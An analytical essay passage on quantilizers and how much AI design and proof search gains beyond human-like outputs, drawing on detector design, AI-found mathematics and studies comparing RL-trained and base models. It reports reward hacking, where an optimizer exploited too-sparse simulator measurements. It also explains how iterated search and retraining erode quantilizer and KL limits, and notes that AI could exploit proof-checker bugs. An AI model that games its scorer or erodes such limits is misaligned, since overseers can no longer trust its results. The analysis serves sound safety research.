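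The ideas behind the designs are more familiar than the layouts. The side-fed arrangement resembles one that the physicist Ronald Drever proposed in the early 1980s, and physicists had already considered using the pressure of light to amplify signals in LIGO's existing layout. Urania extended these ideas and combined them in new ways. But the explanations cover only a small part of the collection, and Hanks, reporting on the published work in 2025, says that many of the computer's tricks remain baffling.

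An expert might have thought of each feature separately but would have been very unlikely to combine them all. If a design needs four unusual features, and an expert would independently include each with a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of including all four is 1 in 100 million. A quantilizer that chose the whole design at once with q = 0.01 would pick it at most once in a million attempts. One that chose the features separately, with q = 0.01 each time, could include all four every time, but the limit on its harm would be 100 million times the harm expected from human designers.

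#### Testing the designs

All of these gains are simulated. The comparison with Voyager included laser and quantum noise, but not noise from the thermal motion of the mirror coatings. When the team calculated this coating noise for the simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short distances between mirrors, so they raised the minimum distance from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized the designs again. The broadband design still needs better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

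The simplified version of the neutron-star design, which the team could explain, is half as sensitive as the original. If that applies across the whole frequency range, it would detect only about an eighth as many events, and the gain would be around 9 times instead of 69.

Manufacturing precision is another concern. The team changed each component's properties by 1% and by 0.1%, then readjusted the lasers and other controls to see whether the detector recovered. It usually did, but some parts would have to be made very accurately.

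Physicists can't test a complete detector without building it, but they can first build small versions of its unfamiliar parts. Krenn and colleagues expect most of the designs to need no extreme changes to LIGO's sites. A failed design would waste money and observing time but would be unlikely to endanger anyone. As with the antenna, limiting the search to familiar layouts would give up a large possible gain to prevent a fairly mild harm.

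### How often such searches succeed

All these examples are well known because they succeeded. A search that found nothing better than the conventional design would rarely lead to a prize or even a paper. Lohn, Hornby and Linden submitted the ST5 antenna for an award given to computer designs that compete with human ones. Princeton's amplifier work won the top prize at a 2022 conference, and USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes another group's work on algorithm-designed amplifiers, which won a best paper award in 2025. The collection of gravitational-wave detectors includes only designs that beat the reference.

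Nobody seems to have counted the failures, but there is partial evidence. *Globalized parametric optimization of microwave components* compares several search methods on three radio components, with ten runs for each. The paper's new method found a satisfactory design every time. A common alternative, which starts from several random points and makes small improvements, produced inferior designs in many runs. These searches only adjusted the dimensions of a fixed layout, which is much easier than inventing a new layout.

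Each success took Urania about 25,000 hours of processor time, or nearly three years on a single processor. The score barely improved for long periods, then jumped when the program found a new strategy. A team with a smaller budget might have stopped during one of these flat periods and concluded that the human layout was close to the best.

If most design searches find nothing better than conventional work, the average loss from limiting them to human-like designs is well below the loss in the famous cases. It would still be above zero, because an engineer whose search fails can use the conventional design and lose only the computing time. The average could also rise as the programs improve, since a failed search may have missed a better design.

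Some searches fail by exploiting a fault in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs subverted their intentions or exposed unknown bugs in their code. Researchers had mostly shared these stories informally because the stories did not fit into ordinary scientific papers. Published papers may therefore understate how often such faults occur, although a collection of anecdotes can't show the true rate.

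Urania exploited a fault of this kind when the team measured each detector's sensitivity at too few frequencies. The program designed detectors that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and poor in between, so they would score very well but be almost useless. The team fixed this by measuring at more frequencies, 100 in all. Restricting the search to human-like designs would also have excluded these detectors, since a physicist would have been very unlikely to propose them, but it would have excluded most of the designs that made the search worthwhile as well.

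Replacing the simulator with a neural network makes these faults harder to avoid. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) proposed this for detectors in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, as Sengupta's group did for chips. A network's predictions contain errors, and a search for the highest prediction tends to select designs whose predicted scores are too high. Suppose all candidates are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best-looking of a dozen candidates will on average seem 1.6 points better than it is, and this gap grows to 4.9 points with a million candidates.

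An engineer can correct for this by running the most promising candidates through the full simulator and then building the best one. For an antenna or a chip, that means making a prototype and measuring it. Building is the more reliable check because the full simulator may also leave something out, as it did with the detectors' mirror coatings.

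## Algorithms and proofs found by AI

A mathematician or a computer can confirm a proof by checking that each step follows from the ones before it, whereas a hardware engineer must build a design to be sure it works. AI systems can therefore search for proofs and algorithms without restriction at little risk, and by late 2026 companies had used them on thousands of open problems. Nobody has tested a system limited to human-like ideas on the same problems. The likely loss from such a limit depends on how much the AI's results improved on human ones and how likely specialists were to find something as good.

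### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices (square grids of numbers) in the textbook way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Larger matrices split into blocks in the same way, so a method that needs m multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices can multiply n-by-n matrices in about n^(log₄ m) steps. Reducing m from 49 to 48 lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792.

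DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for better ways to multiply matrices as a game for one player. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the player tries to clear the board in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor learned from its own games and from puzzles made of random patterns, with no human methods among its examples. It found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, it found thousands of methods that use 49 multiplications and none that use fewer.

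AlphaTensor cut the record for multiplying 5-by-5 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 by transforming AlphaTensor's method. They could evidently work with its output right away, much as Go professionals took up AlphaGo's moves.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, discovered 56 years earlier, needs 49. Applying the new method recursively at six levels, to matrices with 4,096 rows, saves about 12% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's. Other researchers soon found a method that also uses 48 multiplications but doesn't need complex numbers.

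For very large matrices, theorists already had much lower exponents, about 2.371 in 2024, but their methods are too unwieldy to use. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Three weeks later, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained it for other theorists. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI followed this in November with a proof that no method can do better. Many theorists had expected the exponent to fall to 2.

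### Propose-and-filter search as repeated quantilizing

AlphaEvolve starts from a language model trained on human writing, whereas AlphaTensor started from random play. As Bérczi, Hashemi and Klüver (2026) describe in *Flow-Based Extremal Mathematical Structure Discovery*, the language model proposes changes to a program, a fixed system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions are kept for the model to change again. The language model stays the same throughout this process.

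One round of this search is close to a quantilizer whose base distribution is a language model trained on code written by humans. Keeping the best of 100 proposals corresponds to q = 0.01.

The second round does not go back to the original distribution. The model now sees the survivor and proposes changes to that, so the cap is relative to what a programmer might write next after seeing the survivor. Let D(x₂|x₁) be the probability that the model proposes program x₂ when shown x₁. With N proposals per round, the chance that the search follows a particular chain of programs from x₀ to x_T is at most

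N^T × D(x₁|x₀) × D(x₂|x₁) × … × D(x_T|x_(T−1)).

With 100 proposals per round, the multiplier N^T is 10,000 after two rounds and 10^40 after twenty.

Suppose an excellent program differs from the starting one by twenty edits. Each edit raises the score, and a programmer who saw the program at that stage would make that edit one time in 100. A programmer would make all twenty in a row once in 10^40 attempts, so a quantilizer that chose the whole program at once with q = 0.01 would pick it at most once in 10^38. The round-by-round search has a 63% chance of finding the next edit among the 100 proposals in each round, so it needs about 32 rounds and 3,200 programs. It reaches a program that practically nobody would write, using only edits that a programmer would make one time in 100.

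This works only if each edit helps by itself. If two edits raise the score only in combination, the model must propose both at once, which takes about 10,000 programs on average. Five edits that help only together take about 10 billion. AlphaStar had the same difficulty with aircraft, which were useless until it had learned a series of steps. FunSearch, an earlier system similar to AlphaEvolve, reduces the problem by grouping programs by their behavior on test cases, so it can keep a promising program that isn't the best overall.

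Other systems retrain the proposer on the candidates that survive selection. If the retrained model imitated those candidates perfectly and the scores stayed the same, several rounds of quantilizing would be equivalent to one stricter round, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. Six rounds at q = 0.1 would amount to one round at q = 0.000001, with a limit on harm of 1,000,000k.

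Repeated retraining weakens a KL penalty in the same way. Bérczi and colleagues write the target of such a search as p₀(x) × exp(βJ(x)), where p₀ is the starting distribution and J is the score. The hospital's KL penalty has the same formula, except that their β is 1 divided by the hospital's β. Each round of retraining multiplies the distribution by exp(βJ(x)) again, so ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

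The restriction can also fail if it applies to the wrong thing, such as a program instead of its output. In the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve revised programs that were themselves search procedures, so fairly ordinary code could produce a table of coefficients that no person would write down. Similarly, an antenna engineer could produce the crooked wire by running an evolutionary search.

Starting from human code isn't always best. FlowBoost, a program by Bérczi and colleagues, has about 2 million parameters and uses no language model. It still beat AlphaEvolve's results for packing 26 and 32 circles into a square, with much less computation.

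### Small gains that settle questions

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved about 63% of the 372, or 6% of the 4,000. Researchers who evolve antennas and chips seldom publish how often their searches succeed. Limiting the search to human-like ideas would have lost nothing on the problems where unrestricted search found no results, at least at that level of effort.

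Several of the best-known results from that autumn concern how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the input, n. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies. The last column gives the input size at which the new method would take half as many steps as the old one if the two had equal constant factors.

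| Problem | Best earlier method | New method | Size at which steps halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 10^376 numbers |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | 10^602 points |
| Multiplying n-digit binary numbers | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 2^−182) | log n has about 2 × 10^54 digits |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | About 300 rows |
| Fourier transform (linear circuits) | n log n | About n √(log n) | 16 values |

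In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026) calls most of these algorithms "galactic", meaning that their constant factors are too large for them to be useful on inputs of any practical size. Even if the old and new algorithms for 3SUM had equal constant factors, the new exponent would save less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers.

Yet the 3SUM and shortest-paths results are important, because many theorists had assumed that the exponents could not be lowered. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions and several related ones. Vassilevska Williams and Williams, in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, had earlier shown that a range of problems either all have methods with an exponent below 3 or all lack them, so lowering the exponent from 3 by even 0.0005 for one of these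 problems is enough to show that all of them have such methods.

The size of a gain also depends on what it is compared with. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the multiplication result an enormous improvement, even though its exponent is almost exactly 1. In 1971, the best method took n log n log log n steps. Martin Fürer's celebrated advance in 2007 removed less than a factor of log log n, and later advances removed far less. The new method removes a power of log n, and even a very small power of log n exceeds log log n for large enough n.

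A first gain can also grow quickly once people know it is possible. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) says the model raised the exponent above 1 by only about 10^−38. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised it to about 1.014. OpenAI's October result on the Fourier transform barely improved on n log n steps. In November, OpenAI proved that about n √(log n) steps are enough and that no method can do much better. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that this applies to the standard theoretical model, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values.

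The Riemann hypothesis shows the reverse pattern. It implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by little more than √n, while a weaker version that AI had already proved limits the difference to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10^16, the full hypothesis lowers that limit from about 10^14 to about 10^8, a millionfold improvement. But according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the weaker version already had most of the consequences for number theory.

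A search to settle a question either succeeds or fails, so the share of the gain kept depends on how often a restricted search would succeed. If one attempt by a specialist has probability p of producing a valid proof, a quantilizer with an exact checker succeeds with probability p/q, capped at 1.

People's beliefs affect p. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces one theorist's reasons from two years earlier for thinking that 3SUM had no faster method, mainly that many people had looked for one and failed. But people who expect to fail look less often, so a model of their behaviour would give little probability even to trying.

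### How familiar the ideas were

#### 3SUM and shortest paths

An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. All the results follow from one algorithm for multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one when only some entries of the product matter. The algorithm modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 method to skip operations that aren't needed to compute those entries.

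Specialists had come very close to this. One of the two authors had suggested the same approach for refuting some related conjectures from 2019. A doctoral student tried it on several multiplication methods and wrote up the failed attempts in 2023, but neither of them tried it on Coppersmith's method. After seeing the proof, the supervisor gave the student's notes and the relevant older papers to two publicly available Claude models. Each refuted the related conjectures in under half an hour and found the key algorithm after one more request. Without the notes, neither model refuted the conjectures in three attempts.

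Two successes and six failures are too few to estimate a probability, but they suggest that most people were unlikely to have the idea, while a few specialists were quite likely to. A quantilizer modelled on those specialists might have found it at a moderate cut-off. The original proof also made the idea look stranger than it was, because it re-derived results it could have cited and used unnecessary algebra.

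#### Integer multiplication

The new multiplication algorithm also relies heavily on earlier work. Harvey says it builds directly on the method in Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, which turns multiplication into a set of Fourier transforms.

Vitalik explains that the algorithm next arranges the values in a grid with many dimensions, each with a different prime length, and must carry out a Fourier transform along every dimension. Two known methods, Rader's and Bluestein's, break each transform into simple operations on pairs of values. The new algorithm handles all the dimensions together instead of one at a time, as is usual, so that the simple operations combine into a standard calculation called a Walsh transform. It then computes very large batches of Walsh transforms slightly faster than anyone had before, by starting some at different stages and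 exchanging values between them.

Most of the parts are therefore familiar, but Harvey still found the result hard to understand. He is one of very few people who know the earlier algorithm in detail, yet after two weeks of hard work, relying on Claude for explanations, he understood only a small fraction of the main paper. He also notes that, unlike most of the other results in OpenAI's collection, this one was not expected to be true. So a specialist who knew all the parts would have had little reason to combine them.

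#### The Unique Games Conjecture

The strongest description of an AI proof as alien concerns OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the October results. The conjecture holds that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of a system of simple equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is as hard as a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reaction of the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said that the proof introduced a "completely new bizarre code", and called it "some alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to test it by looking at a few places.

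By the end of October, after studying the proof with several colleagues and an AI model, Moshkovitz had changed her description of the code to "Hadamard with a noise test" (Aaronson, 2026). The Hadamard code is a standard tool that earlier attempts at a proof had used. In early November she gave a three-hour lecture on why those attempts got stuck and how the new code avoids the problem.

Part of the original strangeness came from the writing. Moshkovitz had complained that the paper had irrelevant citations and scattered claims. But experts can also make an idea sound natural once they know it works, so the later description doesn't show that anyone was likely to think of it. The 2023 notes on 3SUM are better evidence because the student wrote them before the AI's proof existed.

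Moshkovitz also suspected in October that a proof using a more natural code might exist. If so, specialists would have been more likely to find some proof than to find this one. Other cases support this possibility. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles. A month later, a simpler refutation had appeared (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). AI also proved a conjecture about quantum computing posed by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. By the time Aaronson announced that proof, experts had understood it and written an exposition. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some years.

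#### Local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it in October, and the result implies several other conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya themselves in 2025, so specialists were making progress on at least part of the problem, but this doesn't show whether they were close to the AI's method.

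On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reactions, including that of the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This suggests that many of its ingredients are familiar. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. But Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

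The Riemann proof is inhumanly long. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A sensible restriction to human-like proofs would have to consider the main ideas instead of the text, because any long proof, even a human one, is extremely unlikely word for word. Even if an expert would write each line of the Lean proof 99% of the time after seeing the lines before it, the chance of writing all of them would be about 1 in 10^76,000. Mathematicians do not yet know the proof well enough to say how unusual its ideas are.

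*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements without proving them. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November. Aaronson expects that explaining the proof's ideas will probably take years.

### Why checkable proofs need less restriction

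The hospital's safety officer wanted human-like timetables because a timetable's score can leave out serious harm. If the goal is a true theorem and the score is whether Lean accepts the proof, the score leaves out very little. A false proof also does no harm before Lean checks it, whereas some of a timetable's harms appear only when the hospital uses it.

In the quantilizer's formula, k is then close to zero, so the limit on harm, k/q, stays low even when q is tiny. Designers can lower q as far as their computers allow, or remove the restriction altogether, and lose almost no protection. An exact check also applies the same test to every proof, however many the search tries. This avoids a problem with engineering searches that rely on estimated scores, in which the best-scoring of a million designs tends to be worse than estimated.

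A stronger search needs a more reliable checker. Suppose one candidate in a trillion is a valid proof and a checker accepts one invalid candidate in a billion. It would accept about 1,000 false proofs for every valid one. Adding a second checker with the same error rate but independent faults would reduce this to one false proof for every million valid ones.

Aaronson warns that bugs in Lean have allowed false proofs, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them. He saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof. Rubinstein checked the proof with Lean's core program and with a second, independently written one, and neither found an error. According to Aaronson, as of 20 November mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one.

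Many results still lack this protection. Leech and colleagues say that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean checks only the statement it is given, so an AI could produce a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community confirmed that the formal statement matched the original the day after the announcement.

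The score also leaves out more if mathematicians want understanding as well as truth. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, passing Lean's check is a proxy objective, and a proof that nobody can follow meets it while providing little clarity or understanding. Limiting the search to human-like proofs might help, but the search could also then fail to find a proof. Mathematicians can instead accept the inhuman proof and look for a clearer one afterwards, as they are doing with the Riemann hypothesis.

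A true result can have harmful uses. Vitalik lists a new quantum attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some encryption, among AI's recent discoveries. A checker can confirm that such an attack works, but not whether publishing it is safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a broader warning from MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

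## Language models: how much training adds beyond imitation of human text

A pretrained language model is the nearest thing to a ready-made base distribution. Developers train it to predict the next word in a large collection of mostly human writing, so it can give a probability to any answer a person might write. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts thousands of maths or programming problems, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Researchers call the model before this second stage the base model, and this section calls the model after it the trained model.

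Language models allow a more direct test than Go or antenna design. Researchers can draw many answers from the base model, use a perfect checker to pick out a correct one, and see whether this restricted search does as well as the trained model. If it does, training has mainly made human-like answers more frequent. If the trained model solves problems that the base model practically never solves, a system limited to the base model's range would lose those solutions.

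### Best-of-k sampling and pass@k

Best-of-k sampling, which draws k answers and keeps the best, is close to a quantilizer with q = 1/k but not identical. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let F(a) be the share of the base distribution that scores below answer a. For a to win, it must come up in one of the k draws and every other draw must score lower. Best-of-k sampling therefore multiplies the answer's probability by

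k × F(a)^(k−1),

a formula that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. The multiplier never exceeds k, but it falls away smoothly where a quantilizer has a sharp cut-off. With k = 100, the very best answers become almost 100 times as likely, and an answer that beats 99% of the distribution becomes 37 times as likely.

Best-of-k also stays slightly closer to the base distribution. Its KL divergence is log k − (k − 1)/k, compared with log k for the quantilizer. At k = 100, these are 3.6 and 4.6. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the best-of-k formula is accurate when the model has far more than k possible answers, but overstates the divergence when it has few.

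Suppose a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and a single answer is correct with probability p. Best-of-k then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A quantilizer with q = 1/k succeeds with probability p/q, capped at 1, and best-of-k achieves between 63% and 100% of that. Averaging best-of-k's success probability over a set of problems gives pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A base model's pass@k is therefore a somewhat low estimate of how well the quantilizer would do with a perfect checker.

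### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base and trained models at values of k up to 1,024. They tested mathematics on six sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competitions, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They also tested programming and questions about images.

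The trained models led on the first attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points on the Minerva benchmark at k = 128. The choice among six training algorithms made little difference. With each one, the trained model's first-attempt score was about 43 points below the base model's pass@256.

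Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could be luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 arithmetic problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The curves had the same shape for programming problems, where answers must pass a set of tests and guessing is almost useless.

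*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives figures that can be converted into q. Zhou trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 three times and tested it on Omni-MATH, which consists of olympiad-level problems. The values in the last column are interpolated between the base model's scores.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base attempts needed to match the trained model |
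|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 5 |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 13 |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 35 |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 92 |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 230 |

The trained model solves about as many problems in one attempt as the base model solves in five, or in nine or ten on MATH500, an easier set. A quantilizer with q between 1/5 and 1/10 would therefore match the trained model's first attempt, and its limit on harm would be only 5k to 10k. However, k is not zero, because a model of human writing produces some harmful answers. At 256 attempts, the two models differ by 0.8 points, which is about as much as training runs vary, so in this study the curves meet but do not clearly cross.

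The comparison gives the quantilizer the advantage of a perfect checker when it answers, whereas the trained model needed one only during training. People usually have no answer key for a new problem.

A base model can do better without a checker if sampling favours answers to which the model already assigns a high probability. Power sampling does this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power, such as 4, and rescaling. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that the method matched a trained model on single attempts, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports the same in several settings with a faster version. On harder problems it has done worse. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. On MATH500 it raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, which was 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning,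 which raised the score to 84.4%. On AIME problems it brought no consistent gain. Much of what reinforcement learning adds is therefore the ability to pick out good answers without a checker.

### Counts of problems gained and lost

Two models can have the same pass@k and solve different problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, recorded which models solved each problem at least once. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per problem for most of the maths problems and between 1,024 and 16,384 for the rest, which included logic puzzles, science, programming and factual questions.

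| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by trained model | Only by starting model | Trained model's successes that the starting model shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 98.5% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 98.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 99.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 99.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 99.7% |
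| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 99.4% |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the gains in reliability were large. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of ProRL was right on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for its starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

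Lucky answers become a bigger problem with this many attempts. After 8,192 attempts on AIME 2024, the starting model had solved 93.3% of the problems and ProRL 83.3%, but 8,192 random guesses at a problem would almost certainly include the right number. A model whose answers vary more will get more right by luck, so some of the trained model's apparent losses may be lucky guesses it no longer makes.

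A more serious difficulty is that ProRL's starting model had learned from answers by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so it doesn't represent human writing. ProRL's counts measure what a second round of reinforcement learning adds to a model that already imitates the results of the first. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no such teacher at this stage, and compared it with its base version at 256 attempts. On Minerva, the trained model gained 12 problems that the base version couldn't solve and lost 34 that it could. On a set of olympiad problems, it gained 25 and lost 61. Newly solved problems therefore made up 8% and 5% of its successes, several times the share in the table, although the smaller number of attempts may explain some of the difference.

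Later studies mostly agree. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released trained models, of up to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Problems that only the trained model could solve in eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to its score. Yang checked 144 physics problems that appeared to be of this kind, by drawing more samples or reading the answers, and confirmed only about five. Under a tight limit on answer length, most of the change in scores came from whether models finished within the limit. All of the starting models had learned from stronger ones, so this study has the same weakness as the ProRL counts.

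*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in factual recall, where the trained models' lead shrank steadily as k approached 256. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 20 of 30 problems to 19. That drop of one problem, or about three points, could easily be chance, but Verma treated it as a reason to cancel a longer training run.

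### Why training loses some answers

Zhou attributes the losses to the small number of samples used in real training. In theory, rewarding correct answers should never make them rarer. Under a KL penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, however rare the answer was to begin with. In practice, a common method draws eight answers to each problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of these groups contain no correct answer. All eight answers then score zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

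Because the model uses the same network for every problem, training on easier problems makes its answers less varied on all problems, and a rare correct approach to a hard problem may disappear before training samples it.

Zhou tested this by adding a KL penalty only for problems that the base model had failed in all eight trial attempts. First-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH rose from 25.1% to 29.0%, and pass@256 rose from 68.3% to 73.0%, above the base model's 69.1%. Penalizing every problem is less helpful. When Yue and colleagues did so with a weak penalty, first-attempt accuracy stayed about the same and pass@128 fell well below its level without the penalty.

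So when a base model overtakes its trained version, part of the reason is wasteful training. As with AlphaStar, a poor unrestricted search makes the loss from restricting the search look smaller than it is. The curves show how much current training methods find outside the base model's range, but there may be much more to find.

### Problems that only the trained model solves

Some recent experiments found that training adds more beyond imitation. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do. On a 300-problem test, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. The trained model solved more problems in eight attempts (88.2%) than the starting model did in 256 (85.7%).

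About 11% of the trained model's successes therefore lay outside the starting model's observed range, far more than in Wu and colleagues' table. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, so a few thousand attempts might have removed much of it. The starting model had also received specialized training on specifications, so again it was not a plain model of human text.

The clearest case comes from a controlled experiment, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), whose hardest problems require the model to find shortcuts. On the top two of five difficulty levels, each with 16 problems, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model reliably solved the problems within 16 attempts. Because the base model failed in all of its more than 32,000 attempts, its average success rate on these problems was very probably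 below 1 in 11,000. A quantilizer would need a cut-off at least that small to solve them reliably, and its limit on harm would then be over 11,000 times k.

The reward in this experiment depended only on the outcome, so a model could earn it by reaching the right answer through an invalid shortcut. In that case, a restriction would exclude a solution that the designers didn't want.

Teaching can further extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they first found problems that the model solved only after many attempts or failed to solve in 256 attempts. They then trained the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, mostly 20 or 30, and afterward used reinforcement learning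 on problems of suitable difficulty.

Curriculum training raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 9.8 points over the base models on three sets of maths problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. If the curriculum-trained models' pass@256 represents unrestricted search, 256 attempts by the base models keep about 81% of the gain over a single attempt (41 of 51 points).

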